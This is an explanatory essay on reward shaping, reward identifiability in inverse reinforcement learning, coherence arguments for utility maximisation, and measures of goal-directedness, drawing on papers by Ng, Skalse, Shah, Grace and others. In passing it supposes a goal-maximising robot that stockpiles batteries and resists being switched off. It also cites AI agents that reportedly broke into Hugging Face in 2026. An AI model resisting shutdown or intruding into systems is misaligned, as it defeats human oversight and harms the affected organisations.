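A learner that is rewarded only for reaching C may take a long time to find it. Trainers therefore often add rewards for progress, which is called shaping, but this can go wrong. If a trainer adds 5 for every step towards C, the walk from A to C is worth 5 + 0.9 × 15 = 18.5. Walking back and forth between A and B for ever is worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3, so the best policy never reaches C. The same happens if the trainer adds 2 to every step, because staying in B for ever is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and entering C only 12. Adding a constant to the utility of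 a whole episode doesn't change any choices, but adding one to the reward for each step can.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards safely. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with a potential of 0 for any state that ends the episode. Then change the reward for going from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

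To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second also adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term is 0 if the episode has ended, and otherwise shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The total change is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. It is the same for every policy, so it doesn't alter their ranking.

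*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change other than adding potential-based rewards or multiplying rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy look best, unless we assume more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that don't come from a potential, and show how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

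For the rooms, let Φ(A) = 9, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(C) = 0. The potentials of A and B equal the value of the best plan starting from each room.

| Move | Reward under R | Added by the potentials | Reward under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 | −1.9 |

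We would say that the agent wants to be in C if we went by R, but that it doesn't care about C and dislikes dawdling and going backwards if we went by R′. An agent that plans ahead with γ = 0.9 would make the same moves under either function.

Now consider an agent that doesn't plan and simply picks the next move with the highest reward under R′. In A it prefers 0 to −0.9 and goes to B, and in B it prefers 0 to −1 and −1.9 and goes to C. It makes the same choices as a planner that maximises R, because whoever chose the potentials had already done the planning. R′ works as a heuristic for this agent, much as "being in the car is good" does for the man who wants chocolate.

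The planner and the one-step agent can choose differently when a new route opens. Suppose a door opens from A to a room D, which leads to a room E, and both rooms have a potential of 0. Entering E gives a reward of 20 and ends the episode. Under R, the new route is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 from A, and the old one is worth 9. Under R′, the reward is −9 for entering D and 20 for entering E, so the new route is worth −9 + 18 = 9 and the old one 0. A planner takes the new route under either function. But the one-step agent compares −9 for D with 0 for B, and goes to B.

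The one-step agent would choose correctly if someone updated the potentials to 18 for A and 20 for D, since the step to D would then give a reward of 0 and the step to B a reward of −9. The planner needs no such update. R and R′ represent the same preferences for the planner, but not for the one-step agent, which under R would get 0 for every move from A and have no reason to go anywhere.

Potentials can also have the same effect as initial beliefs about reward. Many reinforcement learners keep a Q-value for each action in each state, a running estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are based on the potentials. If both learners stay in A for a step, the first, whose estimates start at 0, receives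 −0.9. The second, whose estimate for staying starts at 9, receives nothing, and the discounted value of what follows is now 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 0.9 less than its estimate. Both therefore lower their estimate for staying by the same amount.

Wiewiora also proved that the two learners behave indistinguishably for a broad class of ways of choosing actions. An observer who had watched them from their first step couldn't tell whether a learner had been penalised for dawdling or had only received less reward than it expected.

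### Which ambiguities matter

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues sort ambiguities about the reward function by their practical effects. They ask which reward functions would produce the same data, and then whether those functions give the same result for whatever the observer wants to compute. If they do, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose. An engineer who only wants a robot to reach a certain room doesn't need to know which of two reward functions she has recovered if both would lead the robot there.

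Their results also connect shaping with affine transformations. Leaving aside steps that can never occur, an agent's preferences between all lotteries over complete courses of events determine its reward function up to scaling and shaping, provided the potential is the same in every state where an episode can start. If every episode starts in A, changing R to R′ with the potentials above subtracts 9 from the utility of every course of events, so u′ = u − 9, with the difference spread over the steps.

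Most observers see actions, not preferences between lotteries. An agent that always acts optimally reveals which action is best in each situation, but not by how much. Any utility of capture below −19 makes the planning vole run from shadows, and any utility above −999 makes it feed in the light, so its policy fits both −20 and −900. This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting the best policy in the same field. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that knowing the best policy is nearly always too little to rank all the others.

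An agent's mistakes can help an observer work out how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. With β = 1, a vole that values capture at −100 feeds under about 1.7% of shadows, because feeding is worth −4.05 and running is worth 0. A vole that values capture at −20 feeds under about 49% of them, because feeding is worth −0.05. If neither vole made mistakes, both would run from every shadow, and the observer could not tell which one minded capture more.

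Many utility functions can also fit the same judgements about which of two courses of events is better. From error-free comparisons, we might learn that a vole would rather be fed than hungry and rather hungry than caught, but not whether it should accept a 5% risk of capture for a meal. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can contain more information than error-free ones if people make more mistakes when the two options are close in value.

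| What the observer knows | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? | Enough to rank all policies there? |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal in every situation | Yes | Almost never |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action | Yes | Yes |
| An error-free ranking of courses of events | Not always | Not always |
| Preferences between all lotteries over courses of events | Yes | Yes |

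These are results about unlimited data, and the second row assumes that the agent's mistakes really follow the formula. Skalse and Abate find that an observer who uses the wrong β still gets the ranking of policies right, since the error only rescales the rewards. No other error in the formula is safe in this sense. (If the observer has no idea how well the agent plans, the reward function becomes far more uncertain.)

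### Changed environments

The reassuring answers in that table hold only if the environment doesn't change. One reason is that an agent's choices depend on the *average* reward of an action, so its behaviour doesn't reveal how the reward varies with what happens next.

For example, the shadow-averse vole might dislike shadows so much that feeding under one was worth −4.05 to it, the same as the average value of doing so for the planning vole. As long as 5% of shadows came from hawks, even the two voles' mistakes under shadows would then follow the same pattern, and we could tell the voles apart only if something changed, such as the hawks leaving.

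Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the environment can cause large errors. Suppose a vole values a safe meal under a shadow at 66.2 and capture there at −1,338.8. When 5% of shadows come from hawks, feeding is worth −4.05 on average, as it is to the planning vole. When the figure falls to 4%, feeding is worth −3.04 to the planning vole but 10 to this one. With more extreme values, we could get any result from an even smaller change.

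Skalse and Abate also describe a grid of squares with a slippery floor, where an agent that steps right may slide diagonally. Two reward functions favour moving right on this floor. When the floor stops being slippery, one still favours moving right, but the other favours moving left.

These worst-case proofs show that some reward function fits the old data and fails in the new environment, but not that an observer would pick it. A naturalist who found that a safe meal was worth 66.2 under a shadow and 1 in the light would probably suspect a mistake. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the reward function can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, not on what happens next, no two reward functions can share an average in this way. But the restriction has to be true of the agent, and this one would rule out the planning vole.

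Skalse and colleagues suggest that observing the agent in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. This remedy doesn't require such an assumption, and the naturalist used it when she removed the hawks.

### Changed discounting

Shaping leaves the agent's optimal choices unchanged only if the discount factor γ in the formula matches the one the agent uses. The one-step agent in the rooms in effect plans with γ = 0, so R and R′ weren't equivalent for it.

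Two reward functions that fit the same choices can lead to different ones after a small change in the discount factor, γ. Suppose an agent can go straight to a goal for a reward of 5, or go through a side room for 0 and then 10. With γ = 0.9, the side room route is worth 9, so the agent takes it. If the rewards on that route were −900 and 1,010 instead, it would still be worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9, and the agent would behave the same way. But if γ falls to 0.89, the route is worth 8.9 with the original rewards and −1.1 with the altered ones, so only an agent with the original rewards still takes it. An observer who can't distinguish the two reward functions therefore can't predict which route a slightly less patient agent would take.

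This may matter for people, because they don't seem to discount the future by a fixed factor per step. Research on human and animal behaviour suggests that hyperbolic discounting fits better. It weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number, and it can make preferences change as time passes.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

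Suppose a person plans to join a gym and exercise, but will prefer to skip exercise when the time comes. If she is resolute, she joins and exercises as planned. If she is naive, she joins but never goes. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she wouldn't go and doesn't join. Her reward function is the same in all three cases, so an observer has to know which type she is before inferring that function from her behaviour.

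Suppose he knows that she is naive, and wants to advise her on what would be best if she discounted consistently, with γ = 0.9. On the rewards above, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 30 = 8.9, so she should join and go. But her behaviour fits another set of rewards equally well, in which buying the membership is worth 14, exercising −46, going home from the gym −30, and the rest is unchanged. The plan is again worth 1 to her at the start, and once she has joined she again prefers going home, which is worth −30 to her, to exercising, which is worth −31. With γ = 0.9, however, joining and exercising is worth 14 − 41.4 + 24.3 = −3.1 on these rewards, so she should not join.

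Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They consider noisy versions of all three types, in environments where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. In nearly all such environments, behaviour leaves the rewards too uncertain to identify the best policy under a consistent discount, unless that discount gives the next step the same weight as the person does. This, too, is a claim about which rewards are possible, and some of them, like the second set in the gym example, are strange. Most of us would guess that she dislikes exercise and doesn't get a thrill worth 14 from signing up, but we would be relying on what we know about people in general, not on her choices.

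### One program with two utility functions

Several utility functions can fit one agent's choices. Two agents with exactly the same program can also be optimising different utility functions.

Two copies of a program that tries to gain resources for itself have different utility functions, even though their code is identical. If they share a world with 10 units of resources, and the first copy ends up with 7 and the second with 3, that outcome is worth 7 by the first copy's utility function and 3 by the second's. Each copy therefore tries to bring about outcomes that the other values less. The same is true of two identical reinforcement learners if each works to increase its own reward signal.

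Two copies of the same program can have different utility functions because the program contains something like the word "me". It computes a function f(w, i), where w is a state of the world and i is the agent running the program. This becomes a utility function over states of the world only once we fill in i, which is different for each copy. If we instead described outcomes from the agent's own point of view, as in "I have 7 units", both copies would have the same utility function, but it would no longer be a function of the state of the world alone.

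Suppose one program seeks resources only for the machine it runs on, and another seeks them for all its copies. While only one copy is running, the two programs behave identically, and a utility function that counts the units held by that machine fits both. If a second copy starts up and there are 10 units to divide, copies of the first program compete for them, while copies of the second have no reason to care which of them gets the units.

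## Whether every behaviour maximises some utility function

One vole's behaviour can fit any number of utility functions, but whether every behaviour fits at least one depends on what the functions assign numbers to. Every behaviour fits some utility function if the functions can score whole histories, meaning everything an agent observes and does from start to finish. But if they can score only a fixed list of options, such as an apple, a banana and a cherry, some simple patterns of choice fit no utility function.

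### A utility function for twitching

Take any policy π that picks a single action in every situation, and define the utility of a history h as

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π picks, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, because it does what π prescribes in every situation it meets, however the world affects which situations those are. A policy that has any chance of departing from π along the way gets less than 1 on average. So π maximises expected utility, whatever π is.

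Suppose a vole with a damaged nerve lies on the ground and twitches left, right, right, left. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. A falling stone also maximises a utility function built this way, if we count its movements as actions.

If a twitching robot breaks down on Tuesday, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches until Tuesday and then stops. The function doesn't assign higher utility to more twitching. A robot trying to twitch as much as possible might stockpile batteries and resist anyone who tried to switch it off, but a robot that merely twitches does neither.

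Rewarding each step that follows π doesn't always make π optimal. Suppose π prescribes twitching everywhere, and the vole gets 1 for each step on which it does what π prescribes. If it twitches in the open, a hawk catches it after three steps, and it gets 3. If it spends one step running to its burrow and then twitches there for 50 steps, it gets 50, so π isn't optimal. To make π optimal, the rewards have to stop for good as soon as the vole departs from π.

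The construction goes back at least to an early version of Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey was studying O-maximisers, agents that maximise a utility function of their own observations and actions, and wanted to find behaviour typical of them all. He concluded there was none, because any agent can be rewritten as an O-maximiser whose utility function assigns 1 to whatever the original agent would do.

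In a later online discussion, a critic objected that the rewritten agent only appears to maximise. It runs a copy of the original agent to determine what that agent would do, labels that action 1, and then performs it, so the labelling makes no difference. A defender replied that the new agent does give every action a number and pick the highest. The defender seems right about the new agent, which would act differently if someone changed its labels. But the original agent needn't contain any labels. Dewey's proof shows that a machine with a utility function could behave like the reflex vole, but this gives us no reason to think that the vole itself has a utility function.

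### Preferences that no utility function represents

If the options are fixed, some preferences fit no utility function. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. A utility function would need u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple), which would make u(apple) greater than itself. These preferences also expose her to a money pump. If she pays a penny for each swap to a fruit she prefers, she loses three pennies every time she gets back to the fruit she started with.

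Some preferences can't be represented by a utility function even though they are transitive and cover every pair of options. For example, a vole might always choose the safer of two feeding sites and consider food only when the sites are exactly equally safe. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second to break ties.

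In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used an ordering of this kind to show that a consistent ranking may have no utility function. Suppose safety s and food f can each be any real number from 0 to 1. At each level of safety, the vole prefers the site with the most food, (s, 1), to the site with no food, (s, 0). So u(s, 1) must be greater than u(s, 0), and we can pick a fraction that lies between them. The fraction for a higher level of safety must be larger, because the vole prefers a safer site with no food to a less safe site with the most food. Each level of safety must therefore have a different fraction. But there are more real numbers from 0 to 1 than there are fractions, so u can't exist.

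The proof depends on both quantities being continuous. If safety and food came in whole percentages, u = 101s + f would represent the vole's preferences, because one extra point of safety would outweigh the largest possible difference in food, 100 points. A naturalist who records a finite number of choices can always find a weight on safety large enough to fit them, so she could never tell from her records that the vole's preferences were lexicographic in Debreu's sense.

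### How both results can be true

The person with the fruit has no utility function over apples, bananas and cherries, but her behaviour maximises one over histories. This is possible because the construction redescribes her options. Having an apple at noon and having an apple at one o'clock after three swaps are different histories, even though she ends up with the same fruit, so a utility function can rank the second above the first.

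We often redescribe people's choices like this. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started, with less money. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to visit Paris for a while and then come home. Her choices make sense once we include the visit in the outcome.

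Philosophers call this fine individuation, and they worry that it makes the conditions for having a utility function trivial. No two choices happen at the same time and after the same events. If those differences always make options distinct, the banana she turned down at noon is a different option from the banana she accepted later, and none of her choices can reveal a cycle in her preferences. One remedy is to ask her which differences she cares about. If she says that it doesn't matter when she gets a banana, her preferences are inconsistent after all. This remedy relies on her reports about herself as well as her choices, so it can't be used with voles.

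Another remedy is to decide in advance that utility depends only on the final state of the world. Suppose a state is defined by the vole's burrow, X or Y, and the number of seeds it has. The vole has ten seeds in X and gives up one to move to Y, then gives up another to move back to X. A utility function over states would need u(Y, 9) > u(X, 10) and u(X, 8) > u(Y, 9), so the vole must prefer eight seeds in X to ten. This is possible, since it might dislike seeds. But if we also see it gather two seeds when it has eight in X, then u(X, 10) > u(X, 8), and no utility function over these states fits its behaviour.

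Restricting utility functions to final states rules out some behaviour only if the state leaves out how the vole got there. If there is snow on the ground, the final state includes the vole's tracks, and a function that scores tracks can reward whatever route it took. The restriction also excludes many things people value. Someone who wants to keep a promise cares about what she said last week as well as how things are now, and someone who wants to have seen Paris may care whether she went there even if she is indifferent between the states of the world after that holiday and another. Utility functions over whole histories can include these values, but they can also fit any behaviour.

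### Does consistency lead to goals?

The construction became important in debates about artificial intelligence because of an argument about consistent choices. Agents whose choices are inconsistent can give up things they want and get nothing in return, as the person with the fruit loses her pennies. A very capable AI system would presumably avoid such losses, so it would choose as if it maximised expected utility. Many people inferred that it would pursue some goal with great determination, and that this would be dangerous if the goal was wrong.

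The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the inference in an essay that prompted many replies. Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the objection like this:

1. Any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is directed at a goal.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't imply that it is directed at a goal.

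Shah used "goal-directed behaviour" in its intuitive sense, to mean things such as gathering resources for later use. A twitching robot isn't goal-directed in this sense, and neither is a program that always picks the option labelled "A". AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the logic, since any observed history is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history highest.

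The argument is valid, and premise 1 follows from the construction, but the conclusion is modest. Shah thought people probably would build goal-directed AI, because they want systems that get things done. He denied only that we can prove this from the mathematics of consistent choice without a further premise about the system's preferences or how people build it.

A recent objection tries to bypass premise 1. An AI system is scored on outcomes during training, so one that ran in circles would score poorly and training would change it. Similarly, animals starve if they waste too much energy. On this view, it doesn't matter that circling would maximise some strange utility function over histories, because no ordinary training would produce an agent with that function. The objector cited the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026, arguing that they couldn't have done so if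 their local decisions had been arbitrary.

This seems a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes, but Shah's point still holds, because the claim about training is the kind of further premise he asked for. The argument would also fail for a system trained on something other than results, such as always following a fixed procedure.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

In 2023 another critic attacked an earlier step, arguing that the "coherence theorems" often mentioned in writing on AI safety don't exist. These theorems are supposed to prove that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in some situations. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would be better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes its four conditions and doesn't involve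 dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does involve them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the condition in dispute. Suppose someone can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, offering a dollar with the egg would make her choose it. She might still be undecided, because with two such different things she may neither prefer one nor value them equally. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that this never happens.

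The gap could expose her to loss. A trader could offer her the album for the egg, and then the egg back for the album plus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she may accept both and end up with the egg and a dollar less. But her preferences don't require her to accept both. She can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has turned down keeping the egg and all her dollars, she won't accept the egg and a dollar less. If she knows which trades are coming and her definite preferences are transitive, she can always follow this rule without acting against a preference.

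In the discussion that followed, a defender of the theorems said that every theorem has assumptions and that informal summaries often omit some. The defender also proved a small theorem of the disputed kind, that an agent's preferences don't go in a circle if it has a price for every swap and no series of swaps can drain its money. The critic accepted the proof but pointed out that it excludes only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and differed mainly over how misleading the summaries had been.

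The construction fits any behaviour, including what a person with such gaps does with the egg and the album. But it ranks the history she happened to bring about above the alternatives. She has no such ranking, so the construction doesn't represent her preferences, and in that sense she can't be described as maximising expected utility. Whether she counts as a maximiser depends on whether preferences are judgements or merely dispositions to choose.

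### Pressure from inside

Grace's reply to Shah relies on this difference between preferences and behaviour. Inconsistent preferences can cause problems within an agent even if an outsider could explain everything it does.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. Perhaps the program's utility function favours exactly this sequence of purchases, or favours agreeing to things. But if its code contains preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then the program has a reason, by its own standards, to change how it weighs them, and so do its makers.

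She compares this with two parked cars, each containing a couple. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second is more likely to drive off once the argument is over.

She also expects such repairs to make agents more goal-directed on average. Suppose an agent values a red ball at between 10 and 15 blue ones, depending on the occasion. If it notices that this variation is wasteful, it will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as 12, and trade more effectively from then on. It is very unlikely to come to value the exact sequence of trades it has already made. On this view, the strange utility functions in Shah's argument are possible, but repair rarely produces them.

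The example of the two cars makes it plausible that an agent's internal conflicts can predict what it will do later. But the argument applies only to agents that have internal preferences, can notice conflicts between them, and tend to resolve those conflicts. A reflex vole does none of this. Grace admits that it isn't entirely clear when an internal state counts as a preference, and suggests that it should tend to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Critics have objected that this defines preferences by behaviour again. One could reply that an investigator might identify such a state partly from the agent's wiring, though nobody can yet do this reliably for people. Grace also says that the pressure towards consistency may be weak. People's answers to Allais's lotteries show that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans consistent.

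### When a utility function is worth having

Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but thinks it overlooks a connection between maximising expected utility and pursuing a goal. We learn almost nothing about a system from the fact that it can be described as maximising expected utility, but if that is the *best* way to describe it, we can conclude that its behaviour is directed at a goal.

A program that predicts the twitching robot could print "twitch" over and over. Another could model the world, work out the consequences of each possible movement, and pick the movement that leads to the robot's actual history. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program's moves, however, are often easier to predict by asking what a good player would do to win than by working through the code by hand.

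The construction is flawed because its description is always longer than that of the policy π alone. To state which histories get 1, we have to state all of π and then add instructions for comparing histories with it. We also can't use the function to predict what the agent will do, because we need to know that before we can write the function down. A participant in *if it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility*, an early forum discussion, made the same point when he said that the function must be specified beforehand.

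For the vole with only two situations, a complete list of its behaviour takes two bits, one for what it does under a shadow and one for what it does without. No utility function could give a shorter description. For the earlier vole with 20 features in its situation, the list takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each possible situation. If a planning procedure and a handful of utilities gave the same policy in 10,000 bits, the utility description would be about a hundred times shorter than the list. But a few simple rules might be shorter still. The utility description therefore has to be compared with the best description that doesn't mention goals, which often isn't a complete list.

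Fernandez says a description can be efficient because it is short or because it is quick to use. Its speed depends on who is using it, and its length depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, since a program in one language can be turned into a program in another by adding a translator. That amount may be large compared with the description of a simple animal such as a vole, so two people could still disagree about which description of the animal is shorter.

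Shah replied that if the test is meant to identify dangerous systems, it also picks out harmless ones. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but nobody concludes that laptops will take over the world. Mice also pass the test, and they aren't dangerous. Fernandez could answer that the shortest program for predicting a laptop doesn't mention wants, even if users find it convenient to imagine them. The mice do show that goal-directed behaviour needn't be a threat, though they aren't a counterexample to the test as a definition of such behaviour.

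### Dennett's stances and patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had been developing a similar idea since the 1970s. He distinguishes several strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about its physical make-up. From the design stance, we assume that it works as it was designed to, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

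*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three cases that Dennett discussed. Newtonian physics directly predicts the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. A computer that plays the board game Go invites the intentional stance. According to the paper, this is true even of the policy network in AlphaGo (a Go program from 2016), which can play well without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than the huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers needed to describe it mechanically.

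Are the beliefs and desires we attribute in this way real, or just useful fictions? In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if there is a more efficient description of the data than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has found it. He used pictures of regular black and white blocks partly obscured by random dots. Suppose such a picture has 900 dots, so a complete list takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, we can describe the blocks in perhaps 50 bits and the position of each wrong dot in 10, for a total of 140. With more wrong dots the saving shrinks, and if every dot is random there is usually no pattern left to describe.

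An agent that wants something but makes mistakes is like the picture with some dots wrong. Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and one more complicated with few. Both might predict well enough to profit from it, and he thought there need be no deeper fact about which of them was right. Applied to the mouse that might want cheese or anything yellow, this view implies that both descriptions could be correct if they predicted about equally well. (An agent that plans badly creates a harder problem for simplicity.)

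### The probability that something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it maximises. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, by Bayes' rule, give the agent description a probability of

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

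M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals an agent might have, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the rules a device might follow.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it usually takes the best move towards it, but with unknown probability ε it makes another move. A device's move depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are six kinds of square and four directions, which makes 24 situations. A rule assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules.

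Suppose the triangle was already moving right and takes five more steps right across empty squares. Each step is the only best move towards the red balloon and a bad move for the other three goals. If all values of ε are equally likely beforehand, an agent that wants the red balloon takes these five steps with probability 1/6. Averaging over the four goals gives M_g ≈ 0.042. The device formula gives M_d = 1/56 ≈ 0.018. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 70%.

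If all the balloons were on the other side, each step right would be a mistake whichever balloon the triangle wanted, and only one other move would be correct. M_g would fall to about 0.0007, M_d would stay the same, and the probability of an agent would fall to about 4%, even though the triangle had moved in the same way. The calculation would leave out anything attractive on the right that wasn't on the observer's list of goals.

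In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues found that some paths were better described as an agent's and others as a device's. A triangle that switched from one balloon to another could still count as an agent, as long as it switched rarely.

Orseau and colleagues also considered much longer lists of possible devices and goals, in which a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. This makes devices and agents harder to tell apart, because a device can be any program, including one that contains a general planning procedure and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that procedure to the description. An observer could penalise devices for the time their programs take to run, but agents' planning would still carry no penalty, and nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. The probability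 that something is an agent therefore depends on choices the observer makes before looking at the evidence.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2024. It starts from a utility function u and asks how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues u than by guessing at random. For a single decision between n actions, the score is

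G_u(π) = max over β of E[log₂ p_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n)].

E averages over the situations s the agent meets and the actions a it takes in them. p_β is the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent with utility function u, and we choose the β that best predicts the agent's actions. The score is 0 bits if u doesn't help predict them, and log₂ n bits if it predicts every action perfectly.

The shadow-averse vole's utilities make feeding worth −1 in shadow and 1 in the light. A vole that always runs from shadows and always feeds in the light scores 1 bit for these utilities. If it does so only 90% of the time in each case, the best β is about 2.2 and the score is 0.53 bits. A vole that decides by tossing a coin scores 0.

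But if u can be any function, Shah's problem returns. The function that gives 1 to whatever the vole does predicts its actions perfectly, so every vole that doesn't act at random gets the highest score, including one that twitches. MacDermott and colleagues therefore also measure goal-directedness towards particular variables, by allowing only utility functions that depend on those variables. For example, we might measure how well utility functions that depend only on the vole's food supply explain its actions.

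They show that an agent can't be goal-directed in this sense towards something it can't affect. A vole has no influence on the weather, so a utility function that depends only on the weather gives all the vole's actions the same expected utility. The predicted actions are then random whatever β is, and the score is 0. The construction for twitching also scores 0 whenever the twitches have no effect on the chosen variables. But someone has to choose those variables, and if they included the vole's own muscle movements, the twitching could count as goal-directed again.

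### Good predictions and the parts behind them

Both measures use only behaviour and what the observer knows about the environment, so the three voles would get identical scores in the ordinary field, whatever produces their behaviour.

Behaviour that fits a goal across a very wide range of situations is evidence about the mechanism that produces it. With 300 features that are each present or absent, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No animal or computer could store a separate entry for each one, so it must use a more compact procedure. If that procedure reliably serves a goal, its parts must respond to whatever matters for that goal, but it needn't assign numbers to outcomes or search through possible actions. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, is compact in this sense and picks good moves without looking ahead.

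*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether utilities fitted to language models also predict what those models choose when they answer freely. In one question, a model had to say which painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. Larger models chose the option with the highest utility more often, and the largest models then available did so in over 60% of cases.

These utilities weren't written to match the answers they were tested on, so they avoid the defect of the function that rewards twitching. How impressive 60% is depends on the number of options, since a random guess would be right half the time with two paintings and a tenth of the time with ten. *Utility Engineering* also concludes that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, but the test can't show this. A model that had learned from its training text which paintings people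 admire most could name the same painting in both kinds of question without assigning a utility to any of them.

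## Separating what an agent wants from how badly it plans

A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and hands it in late. Most people would say that he wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. But an observer who assumed he planned well would have to conclude that he wanted to finish late. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses this example to show how easily a faulty estimate can be mistaken for an odd desire. Another observer might assume that the student cares too much about the near future, and conclude that he enjoys writing through the night. A program that believed this and tried to help him might delete the paper so that he could enjoy rewriting it.

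So far, the uncertainty about utility functions has mostly concerned agents that choose well or whose mistakes follow a known formula. If the observer also has to work out how well the agent plans, any odd action may come from an odd value or a faulty heuristic.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is a procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward function into a policy π, so that

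π = p(R).

The observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and has to split it into a planner p and a reward function R. All the agent's biases, habits and miscalculations belong to p.

Suppose every shadow in the shadow-averse vole's field now comes from a cloud. The 2 points it takes off feeding under a shadow could be a dislike or a safety rule, and each description gives a sensible pair of planner and reward function. In the first pair, the dislike belongs to R, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the second, R counts only food, and a nervous planner takes off the 2 points before it compares the actions. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the vole, because a drug that made it feed under shadows would get the second vole more of what it wants but make the first do something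 it dislikes.

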